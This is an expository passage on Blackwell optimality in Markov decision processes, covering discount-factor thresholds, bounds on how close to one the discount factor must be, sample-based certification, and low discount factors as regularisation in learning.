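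The lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* reach the same conclusion by contradiction. Consider an infinite sequence of discount factors $\gamma$ approaching one. Because there are finitely many policies, some policy is optimal at infinitely many of these discount factors. Suppose this policy also fails to be optimal at infinitely many discount factors approaching one. Because there are finitely many policies and states, one other policy must then have a higher value in the same state infinitely often. The two policies' values in that state would cross infinitely often, which is impossible.

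The discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore split into finitely many segments, with one policy optimal throughout each, as Pitera and Stettner (2026) point out in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*. The policy for the segment nearest 1 is Blackwell optimal. There may be several such policies, but Grand-Clément and Petrik note that they all have the same value at every $\gamma$. Their values are ratios of polynomials in $\gamma$ that agree at infinitely many points near 1, so they must be identical.

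### Where the proof breaks down

The proof compares a finite number of policies, so it fails if the optimal policy may have to change over time, because there are infinitely many such policies. Pitera and Stettner study an agent that dislikes variation in its total reward. Discounting shrinks later rewards, which makes the agent less cautious about them, so the best action in a state can depend on how many steps have passed. A weaker result still holds under a strong assumption about how the process mixes. For any step $n$, the decision rule that a sufficiently patient agent would use at that step is optimal for the long-run average version of the same objective if it is used forever. How patient the agent must be can depend on $n$.

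A Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist when the agent can't observe the state directly. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* proves that in this setting, for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, some strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for every discount factor close enough to one, and gives an example in which no strategy achieves this with $\varepsilon = 0$. Problems with infinitely many states may also lack a Blackwell-optimal policy, although some have one.

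In an example from the Brown University notes, one server handles two classes of customer, and any number of customers may be waiting, so there are infinitely many states. Class 1 customers pay more, and the server must finish any job it starts. At every interest rate, one of two rules is optimal. One is to serve everyone but give class 1 priority. The other is to serve only class 1, leaving the server idle when none are waiting so that it is free when the next one arrives. Serving everyone is Blackwell optimal as long as the server can keep up with arrivals.

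Suppose that class 1 customers pay ten times as much as class 2 customers and arrive half as fast as the server can complete jobs, and that job lengths are exponentially distributed. The formulas in the notes then imply that the server should refuse class 2 customers if it discounts rewards by between about 22% and 90% per average job length. In that range, the server turns away paying customers indefinitely to avoid short delays to better-paid jobs. A server that discounts even more heavily accepts them, because a small payment soon is worth more than a larger one from a class 1 customer who has yet to arrive.

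### From average reward to Blackwell optimality

Blackwell optimality is stricter than average-reward optimality, and the expansion of discounted value around $\gamma = 1$ shows by how much. Write $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$. The earlier version of this expansion stopped at the average reward $g$ and the bias $b$, with an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches one. Because the value of a policy is a ratio of polynomials, that error is itself a series in powers of $\varepsilon$. The full expansion is

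$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{g}{\varepsilon} + b + c_1\varepsilon + c_2\varepsilon^2 + \dots,$$

which mathematicians call a Laurent expansion because it includes a negative power. For the machine without maintenance, starting in the running state, the series is

$$\frac{0.833}{\varepsilon} + 0.278 - 0.185\,\varepsilon + 0.123\,\varepsilon^2 - \dots$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, each term matters more than all the later ones combined. So if two policies tie on average reward and bias, the first of $c_1, c_2, \dots$ that differs between them decides which is better, much as the first differing letter decides the order of two words in a dictionary.

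Suppose an agent makes a single choice between four streams of reward:

| Rewards | Discounted value | Average reward | Bias | $c_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | $1/\varepsilon$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1, 1, … | $1/\varepsilon - \varepsilon$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | $1/\varepsilon - 1$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, … | $0.9/\varepsilon + 4.1$ | 0.9 | 4.1 | 0 |

The stream that starts with 5 is best for $\gamma$ below 0.976, but it has the lowest average reward. The other three have the best possible average. Of these, 0, 1, 1, 1, … has a lower bias because it never recovers the unit of reward it misses on the first step. The stream 0, 2, 1, 1, … recovers that unit on the next step, so it has the same bias as the constant stream. Only the constant stream is Blackwell optimal, because it gives that unit one step earlier.

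A Blackwell-optimal agent therefore still prefers early rewards, but only to break ties between policies with the same average reward and bias. From the second step on, the cumulative rewards of the streams 0, 2, 1, 1, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, … are equal, so a designer who cares about total reward has no reason to prefer either. That designer only needs a policy with the best bias among those with the best average reward.

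The mathematician Arthur Veinott turned these comparisons into a ladder of criteria in 1969. A policy $\pi$ is $d$-sensitive optimal if

$$\liminf_{\gamma \to 1}\,(1-\gamma)^{-d}\left[V_\gamma^{\pi}(s) - V_\gamma^{\pi'}(s)\right] \ge 0$$

for every rival $\pi'$ and every state $s$. With $d = -1$, the factor in front is $1-\gamma$, which leaves only the difference in average reward. With $d = 0$, the criterion also requires the best bias. Sladký (1974), in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, notes that Blackwell had called such policies "nearly optimal", because their shortfall from the best discounted value vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches one. Each higher $d$ compares one more coefficient, and a Blackwell-optimal policy satisfies the criterion for every $d$.

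In an MDP with $n$ states, checking finitely many coefficients is enough to establish that a policy is Blackwell optimal. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, cite Veinott's result that any $(n-2)$-sensitive optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. With two states, it is therefore enough to check average reward and bias.

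The reason for a finite limit is visible in a formula that Sladký attributes to Miller and Veinott. It uses the interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$ in place of $\varepsilon$, which changes the later coefficients but not the ranking of policies:

$$V_\gamma^\pi = (1+\rho)\left[\frac{g}{\rho} + b - \rho\,Hb + \rho^2 H^2 b - \dots\right].$$

The matrix $H$ converts the rewards under a policy into its bias, so $b = Hr$. Applying $H$ to a coefficient and reversing the sign gives the next one. In the earlier example of a machine that needs five steps of set-up, the bias is −5 at the start, then −4, −3, −2, −1 and finally 0. Treating these numbers as rewards and applying $H$ gives a total of −15 from the start, so the next coefficient there is 15. Because the same matrix generates all the coefficients and there are only $n$ states, every coefficient after some point is a combination of earlier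 ones and adds no new information.

Some MDPs require far fewer comparisons. Gaubert and colleagues show that if transitions are deterministic and rewards are whole numbers of size at most $W$, the required $d$ grows no faster than about $\sqrt{n\log W}$.

### Two thresholds that are easy to confuse

A Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal from some discount factor onwards, but another policy may tie with it above that point. Grand-Clément and Petrik demonstrate this with an agent that chooses once between three actions. After the rewards listed here, nothing more happens:

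| Action | Rewards | Discounted value | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | $1$ | 1 |
| $a_2$ | 0, 6, −8 | $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$ | −2 |
| $a_3$ | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | $\tfrac{8}{3}\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$ | 8/9 |

Subtracting the values of $a_2$ and $a_3$ from that of $a_1$ gives

$$1 - V^{a_2} = 8\left(\gamma - \tfrac14\right)\left(\gamma - \tfrac12\right), \qquad 1 - V^{a_3} = \tfrac{16}{9}\left(\gamma - \tfrac34\right)^2.$$

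Below $\gamma = 1/4$, $a_1$ is best because the agent heavily discounts the reward of 6. Between 1/4 and 1/2, $a_2$ is best because the agent gives more weight to the 6 but still heavily discounts the loss of 8. Above 1/2, the loss offsets enough of the gain to make $a_1$ best again. At exactly 3/4, however, $a_3$ is also worth 1, so an algorithm that solves the problem at this discount factor may return $a_3$, which is not Blackwell optimal.

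Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore distinguish two thresholds. The first, $\gamma(\pi)$, is the discount factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy $\pi$ remains optimal, and it is 1/2 in this example. The second, the Blackwell discount factor $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$, is the smallest threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, and it is 3/4 in this example. Researchers had often assumed that any $\gamma$ above $\gamma(\pi)$ was high enough to guarantee a Blackwell-optimal policy, and Dewanto and Gallagher used the symbol $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ for $\gamma(\pi)$. A designer who solves a discounted problem and uses whatever policy comes out needs a discount factor above $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ to be sure that the policy is Blackwell optimal.

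Between the two thresholds, only isolated discount factors cause problems. The Blackwell-optimal policy $\pi$ is optimal at every discount factor above $\gamma(\pi)$, so another policy can at most tie with it. A policy that is not Blackwell optimal can tie with $\pi$ at only finitely many of these discount factors. An exact tie at the designer's chosen $\gamma$ is therefore unlikely, but a near-tie is more likely and can lead an approximate algorithm to choose a policy that is not Blackwell optimal.

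The mistake can also be expensive. In the example with three actions, choosing $a_3$ costs only 1/9 in total reward, and the average reward is zero whatever the agent does. Compare instead a policy that earns 16 on every step with one that earns 7, then 31, then 15 on every later step. The difference in their discounted values is

$$\frac{16\left(\gamma - \tfrac34\right)^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

The policy that earns 16 per step is optimal at every discount factor, so $\gamma(\pi) = 0$. But both policies are worth 64 at $\gamma = 3/4$, so $\gamma_{\text{bw}} = 3/4$. At $\gamma = 0.76$ their values differ by 0.01%, and an algorithm with a slightly larger error could choose the policy that earns 15 per step and give up 6% of the long-run reward.

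A designer who cares only about average reward may not need a discount factor above $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) defines a threshold for each $d$, above which every discounted-optimal policy is $d$-sensitive optimal. None of these thresholds is higher than $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$. With the actions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the threshold for average reward is 0, because all three actions have the same average, while the threshold for bias is 3/4. The thresholds are much closer to one in some MDPs than in others.

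### Raising the discount factor can make behaviour worse

In the example with three actions, raising $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.4 changes the best action from $a_1$, with a total reward of 1, to $a_2$, with a total of −2. Only a further increase in $\gamma$ corrects this worse long-run result. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that such reversals can happen any number of times. For any odd number $N$ of intervals and any cut points $0 < \gamma_1 < \dots < \gamma_{N-1} < 1$ between them, there is an MDP with $N+1$ states and two policies that alternate as the unique best policy from one interval to the next.

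In their construction, one action pays 1 and ends the task. The other leads through a fixed sequence of rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{N-1}$, so its value is a polynomial in $\gamma$ with those rewards as coefficients. A polynomial of degree $N-1$ can pass through any $N$ chosen points. They make it equal 0.9 at $\gamma = 0$ and 1 at every cut point, which means that

$$1 - V_\gamma = 0.1\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_1}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_2}\right)\cdots\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_{N-1}}\right).$$

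This difference changes sign at each cut point and nowhere else. The number of cut points is even, so the action that yields 1 is best in the last interval as well as the first.

With cut points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards of the longer sequence are approximately 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The longer sequence is best for discount factors between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, although its undiscounted total is 0.9. Its advantage is at most about 0.004, but replacing the factor 0.1 with a larger number increases every difference proportionally.

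The same method can produce reversals in average reward. Suppose one policy earns 1 on every step, and the other earns 0.9, 1.94, −1.70, 3.50 and then 0.9 on every later step. These are the running totals of the rewards in the previous example, so the difference in discounted value is the earlier difference divided by $1-\gamma$, and it changes sign at the same four cut points. The average reward of the optimal policy is 1 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.7$ and 1 again at $\gamma = 0.9$. A designer who tried only 0.5 and 0.7 might conclude that raising $\gamma$ lowers the average reward.

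By Descartes' rule of signs, the discounted values of two policies cross at most as many times, as $\gamma$ varies, as the difference between their expected rewards changes sign over time. Building the better machine means earning less for $d$ steps and more on every later step. The sign changes once, so there is one threshold, and raising $\gamma$ can only move the agent towards building. An agent can switch back and forth only if the advantage also passes back and forth between the policies over time, as when an early gain brings a later loss.

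## How close to one is close enough, and whether data can tell

Solving a discounted problem with $\gamma$ above $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy, but the designer first has to know how high $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ is. Comparing all policies is rarely practical, because even an MDP with 20 states and two actions per state has more than a million policies. Researchers have therefore looked for upper bounds on $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ that depend only on a few basic properties of the MDP.

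### A bound from the spacing of roots

The number of states alone does not bound the threshold. In the earlier choice between a higher reward rate and a one-off payment of 5, the threshold is $1-\delta/5$ if the rates differ by $\delta$, so it approaches one as $\delta$ shrinks. A bound therefore also requires a limit on how finely rewards and probabilities can vary, usually that they are all fractions with a common denominator $M$.

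Under this assumption, the discount factors at which two policies have equal value are roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. In the earlier example of a machine with optional maintenance, the polynomial is

$$(1-\gamma)(2-\gamma)(5-7\gamma).$$

Maintenance is the better choice for discount factors between the root at 5/7 and 1. The root at 2 is not a possible discount factor, and the root at 1 occurs in every such comparison. Unless $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ is zero, it is also a root of one of these polynomials. Two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can be very close only if its degree is high or its coefficients are large, so $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ must be below 1 by at least a distance that depends on the degree and coefficients.

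Andersson and Miltersen first used the spacing of roots in this way in 2009, as Allamigeon and colleagues note, for a class of two-player games that includes MDPs. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a bound specifically for MDPs in 2023. For $n$ states and rewards whose numerators are at most $W$ in size, they proved that $\gamma_{\text{bw}} < 1-\eta$, where

$$\eta = \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2n-1, \qquad L = 2nW M^{2n}4^n.$$

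Here $N$ is the degree of the polynomial and $L$ is an upper bound on the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. With two states, a denominator of 10 and reward numerators up to 10, $N$ is 3 and $L$ is 6.4 million. The bound then guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only if $\gamma$ is at least about $1 - 4\times10^{-23}$. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a discount factor that close to 1, since its largest value below 1 is about $1 - 10^{-16}$.

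### Comparing policies that differ in one state

In 2025, Gaubert and colleagues reduced the requirement for the same example to about $1-10^{-6}$. They bounded the coefficients more tightly and used a theorem about how close a root can be to 1, a narrower question than how close any two roots can be.

A paper of October 2026 by Allamigeon and colleagues reduces it further, to 0.9992. It uses the fact that if a policy $\pi$ is not optimal at some discount factor, then changing its action in a single state is enough to improve it. The gain from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi$ is

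$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V_\gamma^\pi(s') - V_\gamma^\pi(s).$$

It is therefore enough to find where these gains change sign. Each gain involves the values of only one policy, so the polynomials have degree at most $n-1$ instead of $2n-1$.

Allamigeon and colleagues also write the polynomials in terms of the interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is zero when $\gamma = 1$. A short argument then keeps the positive roots away from zero. Divide the polynomial by a power of $\rho$ so that its constant term is not zero. Because this term is a whole number, its size is at least 1. If the largest coefficient has size $H$, the other terms add up to at most $H(\rho+\rho^2+\dots) = H\rho/(1-\rho)$, so they can cancel the constant term only if $\rho \ge 1/(H+1)$. The paper bounds $H$ and concludes that at the threshold

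$$\frac{1}{\rho_{\text{bw}}} \le 4W M^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

The effective horizon is $1 + 1/\rho$. For the example with two states, the three bounds compare as follows:

| Source | Sufficient discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023 | $1-4\times10^{-23}$ | $2.5\times10^{22}$ |
| Gaubert and colleagues, 2025 | $1-10^{-6}$ | 960,000 |
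| Allamigeon and colleagues, 2026 | 0.99917 | 1,201 |

### MDPs that need extreme patience

No bound for two-state MDPs of this kind can be lower than 0.9948, because Allamigeon and colleagues construct one with that threshold. With rewards shifted into the permitted range, an agent can earn 9 per step forever or try to reach a state that yields 10 per step forever. Each try yields −10 instead of 9 and succeeds with probability 1/10. On average, the agent needs ten tries to succeed, and it gives up 19 on each try to gain 1 per step afterwards. Trying is better only if $\gamma > 190/191 \approx 0.9948$, which means an effective horizon of more than 191 steps.

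With more states, the agent has to succeed $n-1$ times in a row, and any failure sends it back to the start. Only the first action of each attempt incurs a penalty of 19, but the agent needs about $10^{n-1}$ attempts. With six states, it needs about 100,000 attempts, and the effective horizon is about 1.9 million steps. In general, the horizon is at least $(2W-1)M^{n-1}$, which grows exponentially with the number of states if transitions are random. The upper bound has the same factor $M^{n-1}$, so the gap between the bounds comes mainly from the binomial coefficient.

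The threshold for achieving the best average reward is as high here as the one for Blackwell optimality, because the agent that never tries earns 9 per step instead of 10.

Deterministic transitions make the weaker criteria much easier. For these MDPs, the bound on $1/\rho$ for $d$-sensitive optimality is

$$4W\binom{n+1}{\min\{d+4,\,\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor\}}.$$

With 100 states and whole-number rewards up to 10, this is 6.7 million for the best average reward ($d=-1$) and 163 million for the best bias ($d=0$). The earlier formula gives a bound of about $8\times10^{30}$ for full Blackwell optimality. Allamigeon and colleagues also prove bounds for Blackwell optimality that grow more slowly with $n$, but these contain unspecified constants. One repairs a 2025 bound by Gaubert and colleagues, who had relied on a number-theory result published without a necessary condition.

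Deterministic MDPs can still have thresholds very close to one. A deterministic MDP can be built from any polynomial with integer coefficients and a root between 0 and 1. The agent can either stay put for no reward or go round a loop whose successive rewards are the coefficients, and the threshold is the largest root below 1. Using polynomials with roots unusually close to 1, Allamigeon and colleagues obtain effective horizons that grow at least like $W\exp(c(n\log n)^{1/3})$ for some constant $c>0$. For fixed $W$, their upper bound grows like $\exp(c'\sqrt{n}\log n)$, so the worst case lies between the two.

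### Ordinary problems and computing time

A worst-case bound gives a discount factor that is certain to be high enough, but a much lower one may also work. For the machine with optional maintenance, the common denominator is 20 and the 2026 bound gives an effective horizon of 4,801 steps, while the true threshold of 5/7 corresponds to 3.5 steps. The six-state example requires a discount factor extremely close to one because its improvement takes so long to make up for the reward initially given up. If all worthwhile plans in an MDP produce their benefits quickly, and no two policies are nearly tied, $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ can be moderate even with thousands of states.

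There is some theoretical support for expecting lower thresholds, at least with deterministic transitions. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, start from arbitrary rewards between −1 and 1 and add independent random noise to each. With $n$ states and $k$ possible moves, the probability that the threshold exceeds $1-1/x$ is at most

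$$\frac{92\,k^2n^2(\varphi+1)}{x}\left(1+\frac{\ln(kx)}{\theta}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the highest probability density of the noise and $\theta$ describes how quickly large errors become unlikely. (Their threshold is the point from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, but with random noise, a tie at a discount factor chosen in advance has probability zero.) For 100 states, 200 moves and uniform noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, the formula gives an effective horizon of at most about $10^{14}$ steps with 99% probability. This is useless for setting $\gamma$, but it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Noise in the rewards does not rescue the six-state example, where the agent still needs about 100,000 attempts.

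Even when $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ is exponentially close to one, computing a Blackwell-optimal policy need not take exponential time. Value iteration does become slow, since the number of passes grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. A designer who knows the MDP can instead solve a linear program: minimise $\sum_s V(s)$ subject to

$$V(s) \ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V(s') \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

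This takes time polynomial in the number of digits in the data, and $1-4\times10^{-23}$ has only 23 decimal places. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the number of digits their bound requires grows roughly with $n^2\log M + n\log W$, which gives a polynomial-time method for any MDP. The arithmetic must be precise enough to handle such numbers.

Other methods avoid choosing $\gamma$. Linear programming can maximise average reward directly. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an older method that finds a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving $3(n+1)$ linear programs in sequence, though in 2023 they knew of no public implementation of it.

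### What samples can and cannot establish

These methods all assume the designer knows the rewards and transition probabilities exactly. A learning agent has to estimate them, which makes the bounds much less useful. If the agent tries each action $M$ times in each state, the observed frequencies have denominator $M$. With two states and $W = 10$, increasing $M$ from 10 to 1,000 raises the sufficient effective horizon from 1,201 to 120,001. The resulting policy is Blackwell optimal for the estimated MDP, but not necessarily for the real one.

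Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, show that a single unknown reward can make the best policy impossible to confirm. Their agent has two states and can stay or move in each:

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | $2+\theta$ | 3 |

The agent knows everything except $\theta$, and the rewards it observes contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. It should settle in state 1 if $\theta$ is negative and in state 2 if $\theta$ is positive. At $\theta = 0$, both choices earn 2 per step in the long run, but moving to state 1 brings a one-off gain of 1, while moving to state 2 brings a one-off loss of 2, so settling in state 1 is the only Blackwell-optimal policy.

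No test can confirm that $\theta = 0$. After a million observations the standard error is 0.001, and the data remain compatible with small positive and negative values however long the agent continues. The threshold $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ is 0 when $\theta = 0$, but for positive $\theta$ the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 only if $\gamma > 2/(2+\theta)$. At $\theta = 0.001$ the threshold is 0.9995, and it approaches one as $\theta$ approaches zero from above. If the true $\theta$ is zero, no amount of data can therefore establish that a particular discount factor is high enough.

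An agent that solves the estimated MDP for the best average reward does badly when $\theta = 0$. Its estimate of $\theta$ is positive about half the time, so it chooses the wrong state about half the time, even after learning for a very long time. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE (Higher Order Policy iteration Epsilonized), tries actions at random and updates its estimates. It avoids the problem by treating differences smaller than $t^{-1/4}$ as ties after $t$ steps. Among policies that nearly tie on average reward, it compares the bias, then the later coefficients in the same way.

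The tolerance $t^{-1/4}$ shrinks more slowly than the errors in the estimates, which fall roughly as $t^{-1/2}$. If $\theta$ is zero, the probability that its estimate falls within the tolerance therefore approaches one, and HOPE settles the tie by bias. If $\theta$ is not zero, the tolerance eventually becomes smaller than $|\theta|$. In both cases, the probability that HOPE recommends a wrong policy falls to zero, but this can take a long time. If $|\theta|$ is 0.01, for example, the tolerance falls below it only after 100 million steps.

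### When an agent can know that it has finished

HOPE's recommendation may become correct long before anyone can tell. Boone and Tuynman therefore ask when an algorithm can stop after a finite time and guarantee, with any chosen level of confidence, that its policy is optimal. They consider only MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other, because an agent that makes an irreversible mistake may never see the rewards it has lost.

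Their answer depends on Bellman optimality. A policy with average reward $g$ and bias $b$ is Bellman optimal if, for every state and action,

$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)b(s') \le g+b(s).$$

In other words, no single change of action looks better when judged by the policy's own average reward and bias. At $\theta = 0$ this is true of settling in either state. An agent that settles in state 2 has a bias of −2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Moving from state 2 to state 1 therefore scores $3-2 = 1$, compared with 2 for staying, because the policy would then return the agent to state 2, losing 2. The policy passes the test even though settling in state 1 would have a higher bias.

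Boone and Tuynman prove that a finite-time guarantee is possible exactly when there is only one Bellman-optimal policy. If there are several, an arbitrarily small change to the MDP can make one of them the only policy with the best average reward, and another can do the same for a different one. Finite data cannot rule out either change. If there is only one Bellman-optimal policy, every other action is worse by some margin, so the policy remains optimal under small enough changes. HOPE can stop once its estimates are accurate enough to rule out larger changes.

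The condition is the same whether the agent seeks the best average reward, the best bias or a Blackwell-optimal policy, so choosing a weaker criterion does not make exact certification easier. Even harmless ties, such as two equally short routes across a grid, prevent exact certification. Near-optimality is a more realistic goal. When $\theta$ is close to zero, an agent that settles in the wrong state loses very little reward per step, plus a one-off amount of about 2 at most.

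### Choosing a method in practice

Average-reward methods remove the need to choose $\gamma$, but most recent ones make assumptions about the MDP, commonly that every policy eventually settles into a single set of states, wherever it starts. Boone and Tuynman's two-state example violates this assumption because a policy that always stays never leaves its starting state. Checking the assumption is also NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large MDP. Average reward can also change abruptly after a small change in policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step but has a 0.01% chance on each step of causing a permanent breakdown, after which it earns nothing. Its average reward is 0, while an agent that never causes a breakdown has an average of 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ their discounted values are 99 and 100. The average correctly reflects the eventual breakdown, but the jump gives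 little guidance to a learning algorithm that adjusts its policy gradually.

A designer who accepts a small loss can use the earlier bound on long-run loss to choose $\gamma$ from the span of the optimal bias. But the span is hard to estimate from data. In the two-state example it jumps from 1 at $\theta = 0$ to slightly above 2 as soon as $\theta$ is positive, and Boone and Tuynman cite a proof that it cannot be estimated reliably in general. Knowledge of the task can instead give an upper limit on the span. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can get from any state to any other in an expected 1,000 steps, $\gamma = 0.99999$ keeps the loss below 0.01 per step. Other bounds use the mixing time, which is how long the starting state continues to affect where the agent is under a given policy. These bounds typically need a limit on the mixing time that holds for every policy, and the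 two-state example has no such limit because an agent that always stays never leaves its starting state.

The simplest approach is to solve the problem for a series of increasing discount factors and stop when the policy no longer changes, but this can stop too soon. In the six-state example, the agent chooses not to try at 0.9, 0.99 and so on up to 0.999999, and tries only at 0.9999999. If the designer knows the MDP, a further check can catch such mistakes. Asadi and colleagues use discount factors of $1-e^{-k}$ for $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and test each resulting policy at the target discount factor by checking whether changing any single action would improve it. The results of Allamigeon and colleagues allow the same test in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches one, where it would reject the policy of never trying, whatever discount factor had produced it. With estimated rewards and probabilities,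 the test is only as reliable as the estimates, and it can still give the wrong answer when there are near-ties.

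## What learning algorithms do with the discount factor

A learning agent must estimate the consequences of its actions from limited data, and errors in these estimates add up over a long horizon. With a lower $\gamma$, the agent relies less on distant predictions, so it can learn a better policy, even when that policy is evaluated with the higher discount factor its designer cares about.

Suppose an agent chooses between a fast machine that earns 1 per step and a slow one that earns 0.9. Both have a 5% chance per step of breaking down permanently, so the fast machine is better at every discount factor. The agent doesn't know this and has records of only 20 steps of operation for each type. By chance, they contain two breakdowns of fast machines and one of a slow machine, so the agent estimates breakdown rates of 10% and 5%. A machine that earns $r$ and breaks down with probability $q$ has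 a value of

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimated values are 9.2 for the fast machine and 15.1 for the slow one, so the agent chooses the slow machine and gives up a tenth of its reward. With any $\gamma$ below 0.714, it chooses the fast one. But if fast machines actually broke down twice as often, the agent with the low $\gamma$ would be making the mistake, and it would lose more reward. A low discount factor helps only if chance errors in the data matter more than real long-run differences between policies.

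### Overfitting with a long horizon

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse this trade-off as a form of overfitting (fitting the noise in a data set as well as its real patterns). Their agent estimates the transition probabilities from $n$ samples of each action in each state and finds the best policy for the estimated MDP at a discount factor $\gamma$. They evaluate that policy in the real MDP at a higher discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

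They count the policies that errors in the transition probabilities could make the agent choose. For fixed rewards, $\Pi_\gamma$ is the set of policies that are optimal under at least one choice of transition probabilities. At $\gamma = 0$, barring ties, it contains only the policy that takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. As $\gamma$ rises, $\Pi_\gamma$ never loses a policy. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, it eventually contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ possible policies, provided that the highest immediate reward is not the same in every state.

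The set never shrinks because slowing the process down can offset a higher discount factor. For example, suppose a policy is optimal at $\gamma = 0.9$ for some transition probabilities. It is also optimal at $\gamma = 0.99$ in a slower process, where on each step the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 (about 0.909) and otherwise moves as before, because every policy's value there is exactly ten times its old value.

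If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent's loss of discounted value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

The left-hand term is the loss from using too short a horizon, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term is the loss from overfitting, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data.

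Consider an example with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ at its maximum of 1,024. The bound is lowest at $\gamma \approx 0.67$ with $n = 1{,}000$ samples per state and action, and at $\gamma \approx 0.97$ with $n = 100{,}000$. The effective horizon that minimises the bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. But the bound is too loose for choosing $\gamma$ in practice, because with 1,000 samples it limits the loss only to 98.5, and no policy could lose more than 100.

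Experiments show the effect much more clearly. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs of this size and set $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.99. For each MDP, they drew 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs), with 10 random actions per run. They planned with values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.99 and recorded which gave the smallest real loss. The best value rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99.

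However, short horizons suit these MDPs because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps. In the workshop with a 100-step delay, an agent with $\gamma = 0.65$ would never build the better machine, regardless of the quality of its data. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Zurek and Chen's sample counts, described earlier, also support tuning $\gamma$ to the problem.

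A similar trade-off arises without any recorded data. UCT is a planning method that chooses each action by simulating many possible futures from the current state. Jiang and colleagues tested it on RockSample, a simulated exploration task in which episodes usually last hundreds of steps. They tried looking up to about 20 steps ahead, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures per decision. In all three cases, an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

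Designers can choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation, planning on part of the data and testing the resulting policy on the rest. On 10,000 random MDPs, this came close to the best fixed $\gamma$ for every amount of data. The test must use $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, so the designer has to know the true objective. It also relies on a model estimated from the held-out data, which can favour short-sighted policies if those data include too few samples to show how random the transitions are.

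### A low discount factor as regularisation

A low $\gamma$ can work better when values are poorly approximated, even if data is plentiful. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer trained programs to play Tetris using approximate value iteration, in which a simple formula estimates the value of each board. A line counts the same whenever it is cleared, so the natural discount factor is 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the programs cleared about 4,000 lines per game. With $\gamma$ between 0.84 and 0.88, an effective horizon of six to eight moves, they cleared just over 20,000.

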